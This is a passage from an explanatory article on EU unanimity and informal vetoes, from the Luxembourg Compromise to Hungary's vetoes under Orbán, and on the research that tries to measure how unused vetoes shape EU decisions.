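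The archives show that the Council switched the proposal to Article 28, which required unanimity, and adopted it on 16 June. The duty on mackerel was 15% instead of the proposed 12%, and on herring 12% instead of 8%. The Commission had dropped oranges from the proposal for Italy, and probably dropped canned salmon for Ireland. Ireland had made concessions too, giving up some of its objections. The process took 63 days. Golub and Ovádek classify proposals by the legal basis that the Commission first chose, so a study of speed would count this as a quick success for a proposal based on majority voting. A study of content would show that two governments had won concessions on four products.

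The veto's effect would be harder still to detect if the Commission never made the proposal. Both datasets begin with formal proposals, but the 1966 agreement encouraged the Commission to sound out governments before making important ones. CVCE holds that fear of deadlock limited the Commission's right to propose legislation in practice. Golub's estimates also leave out 121 directives that the Commission proposed but later withdrew, and cover the remaining 1,141. If governments blocked some of the withdrawn directives by refusing to let them come to a vote, those would be the stillborn proposals that Teasdale had in mind, and leaving them out would make majority voting look faster than it was.

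Golub and Ovádek themselves supply a small piece of evidence for anticipation. The Commission mentioned the Paris declaration in only one of the 28 tariff cases. They suggest that the Commission met resistance to majority voting and presumed that insisting would be fruitless.

However, softening cannot explain everything. If the informal veto had turned majority voting into unanimity, the Commission would have had to soften proposals under both rules, and they should have taken about equally long to pass, but they did not. If the veto was that strong, the difference must therefore come from subject matter or from the withdrawn proposals.

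The two studies are good evidence against the claims that the compromise paralysed the EEC in the 1970s and that any government could stop any law. They are much weaker evidence about the content of the laws. Golub and Ovádek also acknowledge that their findings are hard to square with the belief, shared by the governments and the Commission in 1974, that states were abusing the informal veto. People who negotiate every week are unlikely to be wholly mistaken about why they give way.

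### A veto that depends on allies

Reestman and Beukers accept that after 1987 governments came to use majority voting as the treaty intended, but make the narrower argument that some states kept an informal commitment to support one another when one invoked a vital interest. They name France, Britain, Denmark, Ireland, Spain and Greece, and call the arrangement the "Luxembourg veto". These states could usually form a blocking minority, so when one objected to a proposal, the others could lawfully stop it by withholding their votes, even if they had nothing against it.

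This version explains the result in 1982, when the commitment failed because France and Ireland thought the claim improper. Reestman and Beukers also cite later cases. In 1999, Britain blocked a directive on artists' resale rights, and France and Britain supported Spain against a directive on air safety. In 2005, Poland opposed a reform of the sugar market in a way they think drew on the same commitment.

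The commitment had limits. In June 2014 the British prime minister, David Cameron, was about to be outvoted on the nomination of Jean-Claude Juncker as president of the Commission, and he explored whether a claim of vital interest could stop it. The French president, François Hollande, replied that the choice of a Commission president did not determine a country's future and so did not justify the veto inherited from Luxembourg. Reestman and Beukers count this as evidence that the commitment survived, because Hollande accepted the principle while rejecting its use. That reading is reasonable, but Hollande may simply have wanted a polite reason to refuse. The reading is also hard to refute, since both successful and rejected claims would confirm it.

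Other scholars consider the informal veto dead. Van Middelaar (2008), in *Spanning the River*, reads the 1966 settlement as the origin of Europe's political order rather than the start of a blockade. According to Reestman and Beukers, he thinks that all governments began in 1987 to accept that a majority could outvote them on important matters. In his view, the emergency brakes, the European Council and the Ioannina mechanism, which lets a large minority prolong talks, have replaced the veto. Germany's constitutional court apparently did not consider the veto dead. In June 2016 it held that the German government should use the available voting mechanisms, including an appeal to the Luxembourg Compromise, against EU acts that exceed the EU's powers or violate Germany's constitutional identity.

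Reestman and Beukers base their argument less on these precedents than on the EU's limited power to make governments obey. In September 2015 the Council voted by majority for a scheme to relocate 160,000 refugees. Hungary, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Romania voted against, and Finland abstained. Hungary and Slovakia had tried to move the decision to the heads of government, but none of the outvoted states invoked the compromise, perhaps because they had joined the EU after its heyday. Hardly any state carried out the scheme. The following year Belgium's prime minister, Charles Michel, spoke of a new understanding that leaders cannot impose a decision on a colleague who is unable to defend it in his own parliament.

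If that is why majorities hold back, a government's power depends on whether the others need its cooperation, and it can have that power without a pact or a claim of vital interest. The refugee scheme is an extreme case, however. The majority had less reason to worry about a rule on mackerel duties, because officials could apply it at the border even if their ministers opposed it.

The named group is weaker since Britain left. France, Spain, Greece, Denmark and Ireland together have about 31% of the EU's population, and a blocking minority needs more than 35%, so they would have to find other allies. The commitment is also difficult to detect, as the trade agreement between the EU and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, shows. According to the French Senate, the trade part needed only a qualified majority, and after negotiations ended in December 2024 France and several other states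 tried to assemble a minority against it. These states may have been supporting one another or may simply have disliked the agreement, and their votes would look the same either way.

In September 2026 France, Denmark and Spain, all from the old group, were among eleven governments that circulated a paper against the excessive use of vetoes (Pala, 2026, *11 EU countries call for measures to overcome veto obstruction*). The eleven want a state that claims a vital interest under the foreign policy brake to set out its reasons in detail so that the others can look for a solution. The paper concerns the treaty's own brake, not the 1966 compromise, under which a government never had to explain why an interest was vital.

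## Attempts to measure what unused vetoes change

To learn whether a veto softened a law, researchers have to compare what governments wanted with what ministers adopted. Archives let them do this one case at a time, as with the fish duties of 1975. Since about 2000, they have tried to do it for many laws at once by asking insiders where each government stood.

### Positions on a scale from 0 to 100

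The largest attempt is the Decision-making in the European Union project (DEU), whose data König and Junge used to predict votes. It covers proposals that the Council discussed between January 1999 and December 2000. A proposal qualified if the news service Agence Europe had mentioned it and an expert confirmed that it had caused at least some controversy. According to Schneider, Finke and Bailer's *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, the researchers interviewed more than 150 experts who had followed the whole negotiation, for an average of 100 minutes each.

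On each disputed issue, 0 and 100 marked the two most extreme positions. The scale matched a real quantity, such as an amount of funding, on only 20 of the 162 issues. On 33 there were two options, and on the other 109 the experts could only rank the positions. A score of 50 therefore often means only that a government wanted something in between.

The experts reported what each government wanted shortly before the Council adopted its formal position, when officials had usually been negotiating for some time. A government that first wanted 10 may already have been asking for 30 because it had learned that the others would never go below 30. *Bargaining in the European Union and Shifts in Actors' Policy Positions*, by Arregui, Stokman and Thomson, describes such shifts as a fundamental feature of EU bargaining and examines them for 28 of the project's proposals.

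The Commission's position raises a similar problem. In the earlier example of the environmental rule, the Commission wanted 80 but proposed 50 because one government would have vetoed anything higher. An expert who mistook 50 for the Commission's preference would record that the Commission got everything it wanted, so the data would show no effect from the veto even though it had moved the law by 30 points.

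### Bargaining models and veto models

The project's members used the data to test rival models of how the EU decides. In procedural models, which follow the legal rules, a proposer makes the best offer that the actors with the power to block will accept, as in the veto bargaining examples above. The main rival, the compromise model, takes the average of all positions, weighted by each actor's voting power and how much it cares about the issue.

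Suppose three governments want 35, 60 and 85, the existing law is at 20, the Commission wants 80, and the decision must be unanimous. The procedural model predicts 50, the most that the government at 35 will accept. The compromise model predicts 60 if it counts only the three governments and weights them equally. If the government at 35 cares twice as much as the others, the prediction falls to about 54. This calculation ignores the existing law, so a reluctant government gains from caring strongly but not from preferring the existing law.

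In *Evidence with insight*, the closing chapter of the project's book, Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén (2006) report that the compromise model predicted outcomes best and the procedural models worst. Models that combined bargaining with legal procedure predicted less accurately the more procedure they included. Political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's model, in which negotiators get their way through implicit threats, did only slightly better than the procedural models. Schneider and his coauthors conclude that the regular use of implicit threats probably explains little of the EU's daily lawmaking, and that the majority makes some concession even to governments it could legally ignore.

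This is the best quantitative evidence that unused vetoes matter less than the theory suggests. But the data omit proposals still pending when the project ended and, like the voting register, those the Commission withdrew. The chapter includes the caveat that leaving these out may have affected its finding of consensus.

The evidence on threats is not conclusive either. Bueno de Mesquita later tested a newer model on EU data and found that it outperformed competing models in most tests, with a larger advantage where the politics came closer to open coercion. But he was testing his own model, and one of its key variables took different values in only nine cases.

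### Decisions that needed unanimity

If one reluctant government could usually hold a law close to its own position, outcomes under unanimity should often lie far from the middle of the group. Schneider, Finke and Bailer report prediction errors separately for each voting rule, which allows a rough check of this. Their models build on the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get if the talks failed.

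The table combines their figures for the two legislative procedures they studied. Each number is the average distance, in points on the scale, between the predicted and actual outcomes.

| Prediction | 51 issues under unanimity | 111 issues under qualified majority |
|---|---|---|
| The median position | 20.1 | 30.5 |
| Nash solution, equal weights | 17.6 | 22.5 |
| Nash solution, weighted by voting power | 19.7 | 28.2 |
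| Nash solution, adjusted for how much each actor cares | 15.2 | 21.5 |

Outcomes were about ten points closer to the median position under unanimity than under majority voting. One would expect the opposite if single governments regularly pulled laws towards their own end of the scale.

However, the size of an error depends partly on the number of options. Schneider, Finke and Bailer point out that a wrong prediction can miss by 100 points when there are two options, while a prediction in the middle of three can miss by at most 50. If issues under unanimity offered more options, their errors would be smaller for that reason alone. The experts also set every scale to run from 0 to 100 across the positions that remained. If one government had already forced the main clause out of a text, a dispute over a minor clause would still cover the full scale.

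None of the four predictions uses the existing law as the outcome if talks fail. For the Nash models, the article instead assumes that each actor would then get what it could expect by chance. The comparison can therefore show that outcomes were moderate, but not whether the power to keep the old law made them moderate.

The model weighted by voting power predicted the outcome almost exactly on 58 of the 162 issues, compared with 31 for the model adjusted for how much actors care. Its misses were large, particularly where governments had split into two opposing camps. Adding domestic constraints, such as a powerful parliamentary committee on EU affairs, raised the average error from 21.0 to 22.9 points. Ministers who say that domestic constraints limit what they can accept may sometimes benefit, but the data show no sign that this usually changes the collective result.

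The researchers also disagree about whether caring more about an issue helps a government. In the compromise model, a government that cares more gets more, whereas Schneider, Finke and Bailer conclude that it gets less because an impatient negotiator concedes more. Because models built on these opposite assumptions both predict well, a good prediction is weak evidence about how governments influenced a law.

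### When small errors hide a veto

Slapin, in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union*, asked whether a veto's influence could be detected in data of this kind even if the veto decided every outcome. He simulated 150 issues on which a proposer always made its best offer to a veto holder, so that the procedural model was true by construction. He then added random errors to the positions, the existing law and the outcome, and used a regression to test whether the procedural model or the Nash solution better explained the results. He repeated this 1,000 times for each size of error.

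With a typical error of 2 points on the 100-point scale, the procedural model came out ahead in every run. With an error of 4 points it came out ahead in 77% of runs, and with 8 points in fewer than 2%. Slapin considers 8 points the least error one might expect in the real data, which include no estimate of their accuracy.

The reason is that an error in a government's estimated position doubles in the calculated limit of what it will accept. A government that wants 35 when the law is at 20 will accept up to 50. If an expert mistakenly places its position at 43, the calculated limit becomes 66, which is 16 points too high. The same 8-point mistake moves the average position of three governments by less than 3 points, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Junge and König (2007) had already argued that tests of this kind need a more accurate account of what the actors want.

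Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014) replied in *Testing models of legislative decision making with measurement error* that Slapin's result depends on an unrealistic assumption. They simulated preferences closer to those researchers had found in the EU, and found that if governments followed the procedural model, it would predict best even with large errors in the data. They nevertheless advise against discarding such models. Thomson had a stake in the question, since he was a leading member of the DEU project and his 2011 book draws on more than 300 controversial issues, but others can check the assumption he objects to.

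Franchino and Mariotto (2022), in *Bargaining outcomes and success in EU economic governance reforms*, offer some support for each side. They examined 35 disputes over the EU's rules on budgets and deficits from 1997 to 2013, using governments' positions at the start of the negotiations. The compromise model missed the outcome by 18.5 points on average, while a procedural model that used the existing rule as the default missed by 31.4. When they assumed that failure to agree would be so damaging that no government would hold out for the existing rule, the procedural model's error fell to 20.0.

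Failure in these negotiations might have kept some countries out of the euro in 1997 and broken up the currency during the debt crisis. As in the theory, a veto is weaker when the result of failing to agree is terrible. The improvement suggests that governments in these talks had formal vetoes that would have been too damaging to use, so the vetoes probably changed the rules less than they would have in calmer times.

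A version of the Nash solution that measures each government's gains relative to the existing rule was the most accurate model under unanimity and the least accurate under majority voting. This is what we would expect if vetoes kept outcomes near the existing rule only when every government had one. Franchino and Mariotto warn against generalising from so few cases, but of all these tests, this one comes closest to showing that a veto changes the content of decisions.

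They also tested how much mistakes in placing governments on the scale affect the models. When they set up the test so that each model was correct and then moved some positions at random, the procedural model appeared to be off by 10.3 points and the compromise model by only 3.3. Slapin described this weakness, and his general point still holds despite the dispute, because a poor result for the veto models could mean either that vetoes matter little or that experts' estimates are too rough to show their effect.

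Franchino and Mariotto treat the positions they collected as sincere, partly because public statistics make it hard for a government to disguise its interest in budget rules. That defence would be weaker in a dispute over asylum, for example. They also think the Commission's moderate positions probably reflect anticipation, in which case part of a veto's effect occurred before their measurements began.

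### Vetoes in treaty talks and summits

Negotiations over the EU's treaties are a simpler setting because every member must agree. Slapin's book *Veto Power* traces how governments have used vetoes and veto threats in these talks. Small states have occasionally overridden the preferences of larger, richer and better-armed neighbours. These cases are good evidence that the veto itself had an effect, since they should not happen if size alone decided the result.

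Slapin argues that a veto is a meaningful source of power only when it is extremely unlikely that any member will leave the organisation. If large members can credibly threaten to leave or to expel the objector, they can continue without that member, and its refusal does them little harm. Such threats play a greater role in other international organisations than in the EU.

A country can get different results from the same veto. Schneider, Finke and Bailer mention that Luxembourg was largely able to block wide-ranging plans to harmonise taxes on capital, but could not prevent governments from gradually coordinating indirect taxes such as VAT. Both subjects were highly sensitive, so the legal right to refuse did not by itself predict how much a government would get.

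*Bargaining Power in the European Council* (Tallberg 2007) draws on 33 interviews, 13 with current or former heads of government and foreign ministers and the rest with senior officials. Although the European Council normally decides by unanimity, the interviewees thought that a state's size, wealth and military strength influenced results most. They ranked the veto second, along with the presidency and leaders' personalities, and thought it could reduce the advantage of large states but seldom cancelled it.

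Participants agreed that leaders rarely used the veto but that it was very effective when they did. Finland's foreign minister, Erkki Tuomioja, said other governments still respected a country's vital interests, although nobody talked about the Luxembourg Compromise any longer. Participants thought vetoes were most accepted in talks on the long-term budget and on treaty reform, where every government has a lot at stake.

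Tallberg finds four reasons why leaders seldom go through with a veto:

- A skilful negotiator can make the others understand how much an issue matters without using the veto. Göran Persson, a former Swedish prime minister, said that it is an asset only as long as nobody uses it.
- The others must believe that the interest is vital, or the objector's reputation suffers.
- Frequent threats lose credibility. David O'Sullivan, a former secretary general of the Commission, compared the veto to a single card that a government can play only once per meeting, even if it dislikes three proposals.
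- A veto only interrupts the talks, so a government needs a plan for what to do next.

Jean-Claude Juncker, as Luxembourg's prime minister, said that a leader who occasionally accepts something that is difficult to defend at home builds up credit with the other leaders. A government may therefore gain influence by visibly declining to use its veto. A study of vetoes cast could not detect this effect.

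Small states could object less often. One prime minister told Tallberg that "Luxembourg can issue a veto once in a decade, and Britain once per week." The participants also thought that enlargement had made blocking harder, because a leader who objected alone faced 24 others instead of five. Luxembourg was still unusually influential on financial services, which Tallberg thinks was because it was strongly committed and could accept the talks failing.

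The other participants said that Spain did particularly well from threats over the long-term budget. One leader said the Spanish were very tough but always had a price. The others therefore knew that a concession would win Spain's consent, whereas they would have had no reason to make an offer to a government that refused everything.

Interviews can reveal how leaders understood the veto, which scales of positions cannot. But Tallberg asked about general experience rather than particular decisions, to reduce boasting and lapses of memory, so he can't connect a given threat to a given change in a text. His interviewees generally credited Felipe González, the former Spanish prime minister, with winning generous regional funding through his use of the veto. González stressed how rare vetoes were and pointed instead to Margaret Thatcher's extreme position on the budget.

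### Voting with a veto in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems because they choose the voting rule and know what each participant has learned. The economists Laurent Bouton, Aniol Llorente-Saguer and Frédéric Malherbe ran experiments on groups in which everyone wants the same thing but nobody knows which choice is best. Bouton describes their argument and results in *What's the optimal voting rule in systems with a veto power?*

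Under consensus, an abstention counts as consent, so a government with mild doubts can only veto a proposal or let it pass. Its veto matters only if everyone else lets the proposal pass, which suggests the others know something favourable about it. The doubter therefore has a reason to keep quiet. If several governments with doubts reason this way, a bad proposal can pass even though most of them privately suspected it was bad.

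For example, suppose seven governments all want to adopt only proposals that will work, and half of all proposals would. Each government has private information that is right 70% of the time. If every government votes as well as it can given how the others vote, one that doubts a proposal still withholds its veto about 70% of the time. Together they then adopt about 19% of the bad proposals but only 52% of the good ones.

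Now suppose that a proposal needs four votes in favour and no veto. Doubters can abstain, which counts against the proposal without blocking it. They no longer have a reason to use the veto, and the group adopts 87% of the good proposals and only 13% of the bad ones.

Bouton and his colleagues call this majority rule with veto power. The EU's rule on formal abstentions in foreign policy is a weak version of it. In laboratory experiments, Bouton and his colleagues compared unanimity with and without this kind of abstention, and Bouton reports strong support for the version with it. His summary doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the difference, so it shows the direction of the effect but not how much it matters.

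The experiments offer cleaner evidence about cause and effect than any study of the Council, because the experimenters set the rules. But they test votes on a proposal that is already fixed, so they cannot show how expecting a veto changes what someone proposes. They also leave out the threats, favours and grudges among governments that meet repeatedly.

Bouton argues that some countries would not join an international organisation unless they could protect their interests fully. If so, a veto that no member ever uses may have had its main effect on who joined, and comparing members' positions with outcomes would miss that effect.

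### Veto threats by American presidents

American presidents often threaten publicly to veto a bill unless Congress changes it. Congress publishes successive versions of its bills, so researchers can compare the text before and after a threat. Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000) did this for bills since the Second World War. It found that Congress usually made concessions after a threat and that presidents were then less likely to veto the bill, so the veto changed the text of laws even when it went unused.

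The comparison starts only when a president objects, so it misses the clauses that Congress left out because it already knew the president's view. It can also overstate the effect of a threat, because a congressional leader who expects one may add a clause just to concede it later, and presidents may choose to threaten bills on which they expect Congress to yield. The original bill, like a government's position in the DEU data, may already be a bargaining move.

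A congressional majority also faces a single president, while a government in the Council usually needs partners to block anything. To apply Cameron's method to the Council, a researcher would need a dated record of threats and the drafts from before and after each one. Council documents contain some of the drafts, but ambassadors usually make their threats in private, so Finke had to infer them from domestic conditions.

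## What happens when a veto is used often

Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister from 2010 to 2026, showed little of the restraint that Tallberg's interviewees described. His government repeatedly and publicly blocked decisions that needed unanimity, often to win concessions on unrelated matters. If a veto works best when unused, Hungary's should have become less effective over those years.

### Counting vetoes from press reports

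Michal Ovádek, who studied the Paris declaration with Golub, keeps a public list of vetoes. *Tracking EU Member States’ Vetoes* defines a veto as a member state temporarily or permanently blocking common EU action by opposing a measure that needs unanimity. The list starts on 24 June 2011, relies on press reports, and includes every reported instance, even if a state had already blocked the same thing. By March 2026 it contained 48 vetoes, according to *The unanimity trap*, an explainer by Heinz and Batista Cabanas for the broadcaster Euronews. Hungary accounted for 21 of them, Poland for seven, and Greece, the Netherlands and Austria for two each.

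Ovádek thinks the list understates how often governments block decisions, partly because journalists miss some vetoes. An old veto can also keep a subject off the agenda, as when Greece blocked accession talks with Macedonia for over a decade in a dispute about the country's name. And a government that knows another will object can stay silent and still get the result it wants. But the list counts blocking a minimum corporate tax the same as blocking a sentence in a non-binding declaration. Some of the rise in vetoes may come from the Lisbon Treaty, which created the post of High Representative and so produced more joint statements for governments to block.

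Ovádek's list doesn't include the unanimous decisions that passed, so it can't show what share Hungary stopped. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put that share at more than half of the EU's foreign policy decisions. Hungary had about 18 vetoes on the list at the time, so the claim would imply that the EU had fewer than 36 such decisions in almost 14 years, which is far too few. Carnegie may have meant Hungary's share of the blocked decisions.

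In a separate article from March 2025, Ovádek calls the vetoes that governments actually cast "merely the peak of the iceberg". He argues that threats also force other governments to accommodate Hungary's demands or compensate it, for example by paying out money they would otherwise have withheld. The best evidence for this effect comes from individual disputes in which a threat was followed by a payment and then the withdrawal of the veto.

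### Orbán leaves the room

Many of Hungary's vetoes were connected to a dispute over money. In late 2020 the EU made its payments conditional on the rule of law, and it later withheld billions of euros from Hungary. *Taming of the shrews* (Kleine and Schramm, 2025) reconstructs Orbán's response from press reports, official documents and six background interviews.

In November 2022 Hungary blocked an €18 billion loan package for Ukraine. It lifted its veto after some leaders urged the Commission to approve its plan for spending Covid recovery money and ministers reduced the freeze on its other funds by more than €1 billion. By then the other governments had also prepared to guarantee the loan themselves, which did not require unanimity, so Hungary was about to lose its leverage.

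A year later the other leaders wanted to open accession talks with Ukraine and give it €50 billion through a new fund, the Ukraine Facility. Both needed Hungary's consent. Orbán's government sent voters a questionnaire suggesting that Hungary should pay nothing more for Ukraine until Hungary received the EU money it was owed. Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, travelled to Budapest on 27 November 2023 to persuade Orbán. Before the December summit the Commission released more than €10 billion of the frozen money after judicial reforms that many considered superficial. Orbán still announced he would veto the Facility.

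When the summit turned to whether to open accession talks, Orbán left the room, reportedly for a coffee, and the other 26 leaders agreed to open them. His absence had the same effect as an abstention. He kept his veto on the €50 billion, so the leaders called another summit for 1 February 2024.

Kleine and Schramm take his exit as a sign that he had pushed too far, but he gave up little by leaving. Accession involves more than 100 separate unanimous votes, according to the Warsaw research institute OSW (2025), and by March 2025 Hungary was blocking the next step, the opening of the first group of negotiating chapters.

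The other governments could raise the money without Orbán. President Macron of France said they had the means to continue without him, and officials began to plan payments outside the EU's usual framework. The Council's secretariat drafted a plan for leaders to declare publicly, if Orbán refused again, that they could not imagine giving Hungary further EU funds. Orbán also lacked allies. Even Robert Fico, Slovakia's Eurosceptic prime minister, rejected his proposal for a joint statement.

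Orbán dropped his veto just before the February summit began. He had wanted any single government to be able to stop the payments later, but the leaders agreed only to review the Facility each year. According to Kleine and Schramm, he won no further concessions for Hungary.

### A veto after a promise not to veto

In December 2025 the European Council agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion over two years. The EU would borrow the money against its own budget, and Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic would bear none of the cost. The other 24 states would pay about €3 billion a year in interest, according to the Greek news report *Η ΕΕ ενέκρινε το δάνειο ύψους 90 δισ. ευρώ στην Ουκρανία* (LiFO, 2026).

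The 24 states used enhanced cooperation, a treaty procedure that lets nine or more states go ahead without the rest. But one regulation still needed the approval of all 27 because it changed the EU's budget. Hungary could therefore have blocked the arrangement even though it wasn't contributing money, and the other states relied on Orbán's promise not to.

In January 2026 an attack damaged the Druzhba pipeline, which carries Russian oil through Ukraine to Hungary and Slovakia. Hungary demanded guarantees that the oil would flow again. In February it blocked the loan, and on 23 February, according to the European Greens (2026), it also blocked the EU's twentieth package of sanctions against Russia. Orbán still refused to approve the loan at the summit on 19 March.

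António Costa, the president of the European Council, replied that nobody could blackmail the EU's institutions. Thu Nguyen, of the Jacques Delors Centre in Berlin, believed that no member state had previously vetoed a decision after agreeing not to. Kiorri's *Passerelles, Article 7, coffee breaks* quotes her as calling it a new way to use the veto.

Unlike the veto holders in the bargaining models, Hungary had no obvious reason to prefer the default, since its opt-out meant the loan cost it nothing. But it could still veto the loan, which the other governments badly wanted, so Orbán could threaten to hurt them at little cost to Hungary's budget.

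Orbán lost the election of 12 April to Péter Magyar. Cyprus, which held the Council's presidency, put the loan on the ambassadors' agenda before Ukraine announced that it had repaired the pipeline. The ambassadors approved the loan and the sanctions without debate on 22 April, according to The Brussels Times' *EU backs €90 billion loan for Ukraine as Hungary lifts veto*. Governments had until the next afternoon to object, and none did, including Hungary's, which Orbán still led as outgoing prime minister.

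Hungary may have dropped its veto because the oil was flowing again or because Orbán no longer had an election to win. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU signs off on Ukraine loan, new Russia sanctions* reports that Slovakia had also held up the sanctions over the pipeline and dropped its objections at the same time. Slovakia's government had not changed, which suggests that the oil was the reason. But the presidency's early move suggests that Cyprus already expected Hungary to give way after the election. It is also unclear whether the veto sped up the repair, though Ukraine had a strong reason to hurry because it needed the loan by early June.

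### After the election

Magyar's government soon lifted other blocks. In June 2026, Hungarian media reported that it no longer opposed €6.6 billion in military support for Ukraine through the European Peace Facility, an EU fund. Hungary had held up that money under Orbán. Hungary also reportedly dropped its objections to the first group of accession chapters after an agreement on minority rights (Zavadska, 2026, *Budapest Lifts Block on Ukraine Aid*). The minority rights condition concerned Ukraine's accession itself, unlike the earlier demands for frozen funds.

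Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026) reports that in October the Council ended the funding restrictions it had imposed on Hungary in 2022, after the new government adopted anti-corruption reforms. Hungary also regained access to Erasmus+ and Horizon Europe, the EU's exchange and research programmes. Orbán had won partial releases of funds while threatening vetoes, but never got all the restrictions lifted.

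### How the others worked around the veto

The treaties' bridging clauses allow a switch to majority voting, but governments have never used them because the switch itself requires unanimity. Formal abstention in foreign policy has helped only where a government was willing to step aside. Kiorri counts two uses of it, by Cyprus in 2008 over the EU's mission in Kosovo and by Ireland, Austria and Malta in 2022 over lethal aid to Ukraine.

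Governments have had more success by changing the legal basis of a decision. Ovádek calls this "competence engineering" and considers it as old as the EU. The 1970s disputes over Articles 28 and 43 are an early example. The EU now treats some defence procurement as an internal market matter, which a qualified majority can decide. It has also used Article 122, a clause for severe economic difficulties and exceptional events, to keep Hungary from blocking money for Ukraine.

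Critics of that use say the EU's Court of Justice could annul such decisions because Article 122 does not define an emergency, although no challenge has yet succeeded. bb.lv's *Brussels urgently seeks ways to tame Orbán and other troublemakers* (2025) reports that Daniel Hegedüs, of the German Marshall Fund, considers the approach neither legally nor politically secure.

The European Council began publishing two sets of conclusions on Ukraine, one from all 27 members and another from 26. Governments can also sign treaties among themselves outside the EU, though Ovádek warns that such agreements get less scrutiny. In a policy paper, Nguyen (2025) argues that split conclusions make the EU look unable to act together, but that letting one state repeatedly hold the EU hostage would be far worse than going ahead without it. She compares going ahead without one state to the euro and the Schengen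 area, which not all members joined at the same time.

The EU has also tried to change Hungary's behaviour through penalties. In 2018 the European Parliament began a procedure under Article 7, which can suspend a state's voting rights, but it has stalled because the other governments must agree unanimously. In *Vetoes from illiberal member states threaten the EU* (2025), Manuel Müller of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs notes that the Commission had frozen almost €20 billion of Hungary's funding since 2022, yet Orbán threatened more vetoes to get the money back. Müller finds that coordinated pressure from key governments repeatedly persuaded Hungary to back down, but that the EU's rules create too many opportunities to veto for the other governments to overcome or avoid them all.

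Some governments still want opt-outs. *Viktor Orbán may be gone, but Europe's Ukraine funding headache remains* (The Irish Times, November 2026) described an "awkward squad" of populist prime ministers who wanted to stay out of a €45 billion loan to Ukraine. A government that opts out does not stop the loan, but the others bear more of the cost.

### Does frequent use weaken a veto?

The disputes described above suggest two opposite effects. Repeated vetoes may push other governments to find ways around them, which makes the veto less effective. Or each concession may teach the vetoing government that threats work and lead it to make more.

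| Period | What Hungary blocked | What it wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2022 | €18 billion for Ukraine | Frozen EU funds | More than €1 billion unfrozen |
| December 2023–February 2024 | €50 billion for Ukraine | The remaining frozen funds and a continuing veto on payments | A yearly review without a veto |
| February–April 2026 | €90 billion for Ukraine and a sanctions package | Oil through the Druzhba pipeline | The oil flowed again after repairs |
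| Until June 2026 | The first group of accession chapters | Under the new government, minority rights | An agreement on minority rights |

The first two rows fit the idea that others learn to work around a veto. Hungary won money by threatening a veto in 2022, but by February 2024 the other states could pay Ukraine without its consent, and it gained nothing further at the summit. On accession, the others could not act without Hungary, and its veto remained effective until its government changed. This is consistent with Slapin's argument that a veto is strong when the others cannot carry on without the objector. The 2026 loan is an intermediate case, since the others had arranged to lend without Hungary but had left one step that needed its vote.

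In Finke's account, ministers carry out threats so that others will believe the next one. By 2024, other leaders believed Orbán would block decisions, but they had become less willing to offer him concessions for withdrawing his threats.

Ovádek's figures also suggest that Hungary may have vetoed less often as workarounds spread. Of its 18 vetoes by March 2025, nine had come since October 2023, as many as in the previous twelve years. In the year after March 2025 it cast only three more. But Ovádek relies on press reports, and Manuel Müller observed in August 2025 that Orbán's blockades barely made headlines any more, so the slowdown may partly reflect a decline in reporting.

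Several observers think that concessions encouraged Orbán. Patrick Müller, a political scientist in Vienna whom Kiorri quotes, argues that easy compromises make governments more likely to block decisions for concessions again. Kleine and Schramm likewise suggest that the money released before the December 2023 summit emboldened Orbán to ask for the rest. The order of events supports them, but Hungary also kept using its veto after the other governments refused to pay in February 2024. Ovádek's list shows it blocking sanctions that December, a human rights matter in January 2025 and aid to Ukraine in March 2025.

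Domestic politics may explain these vetoes better than the results of earlier ones do. Nguyen says governments often use vetoes near elections to show voters that they are standing up to Brussels. In February 2026 Zselyke Csaky told a newspaper that Orbán had always used the veto as a bargaining chip but was now driven more by the coming election (Centre for European Reform, *Hungary plays the spoiler in Europe, as Orban seeks votes at home*, 2026). A prime minister who wants a public fight gains from a veto even if other governments concede nothing, so refusing concessions may not deter him.

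Kleine and Schramm argue that leaders resist abuses of the veto when newspaper coverage makes concessions embarrassing at home. French and German papers covered Orbán much more, and mostly critically, before the summits where leaders stood firm. But coverage also surged before the December 2022 summit, where leaders gave way. Kleine and Schramm studied only two disputes, both chosen because leaders had responded strongly, and they present the work as a first check of whether their explanation is plausible.

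Their other case shows that firmness has risks too. In 2015 and 2016 David Cameron, the British prime minister, sought special terms for Britain, including limits on the free movement of people, before a referendum on leaving the EU. François Hollande feared that concessions would open a "Pandora's box" of further demands. The leaders kept to their principles and gave Cameron far less than he asked for, but Britain voted to leave four months later.

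### Who decides whether an interest is vital

Curbing abuse of the veto requires recognising it, and governments do not admit to blackmail. Slominski and Patrick Müller describe Hungary's method as "soft" hostage-taking. When Hungary delayed Finland's and Sweden's entry into NATO, for example, its government said parliament was too busy with reforms Brussels had demanded. Kiorri and Yilmaz point out in *Is the EU done with member states using vetoes* that no formal safeguard distinguishes a veto that protects sovereignty from one used as leverage.

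Even an obvious link may be legitimate. In Verfassungsblog's *A Deal Is a Deal* (2026), Schramm argues that it is illegitimate to make consent depend on a weakly related or unrelated matter to exploit unanimity rather than to solve a problem. A reader, Victor Loxen, replied that connecting unconnected matters is central to politics and that Schramm had not justified his standard. Loxen has a point, because the logrolling that König and Junge credit with producing consensus also links unrelated files. The stronger complaint about March 2026 is that Orbán had already accepted the deal and received his opt-out.

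Von Ondarza and Stürzer would let the other governments judge any state's claim that a decision affects its vital interests. Their proposal, which builds on an idea from a Franco-German expert group, would move the Council to majority voting in sensitive fields but keep such claims as a "sovereignty safety net". If a qualified majority of the Council accepted the claim, the matter would go to the European Council, where the leaders would have to find a solution that everyone could support. If not, the Council could vote.

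They say the foreign policy brake in Article 31 already provides for this kind of review. Under the treaty, however, a qualified majority decides only whether to refer the matter to the leaders. If too few governments support the referral, the objector has still stopped the decision. Under the SWP proposal, the objector would need other governments' support to stop a decision.

If this safety net had covered the 2026 loan, Hungary would have needed a qualified majority to accept that the loan touched a vital interest. Slovakia was the only other state holding up decisions over the pipeline, so the Council would probably have overridden Hungary's claim, as it did Britain's in 1982.

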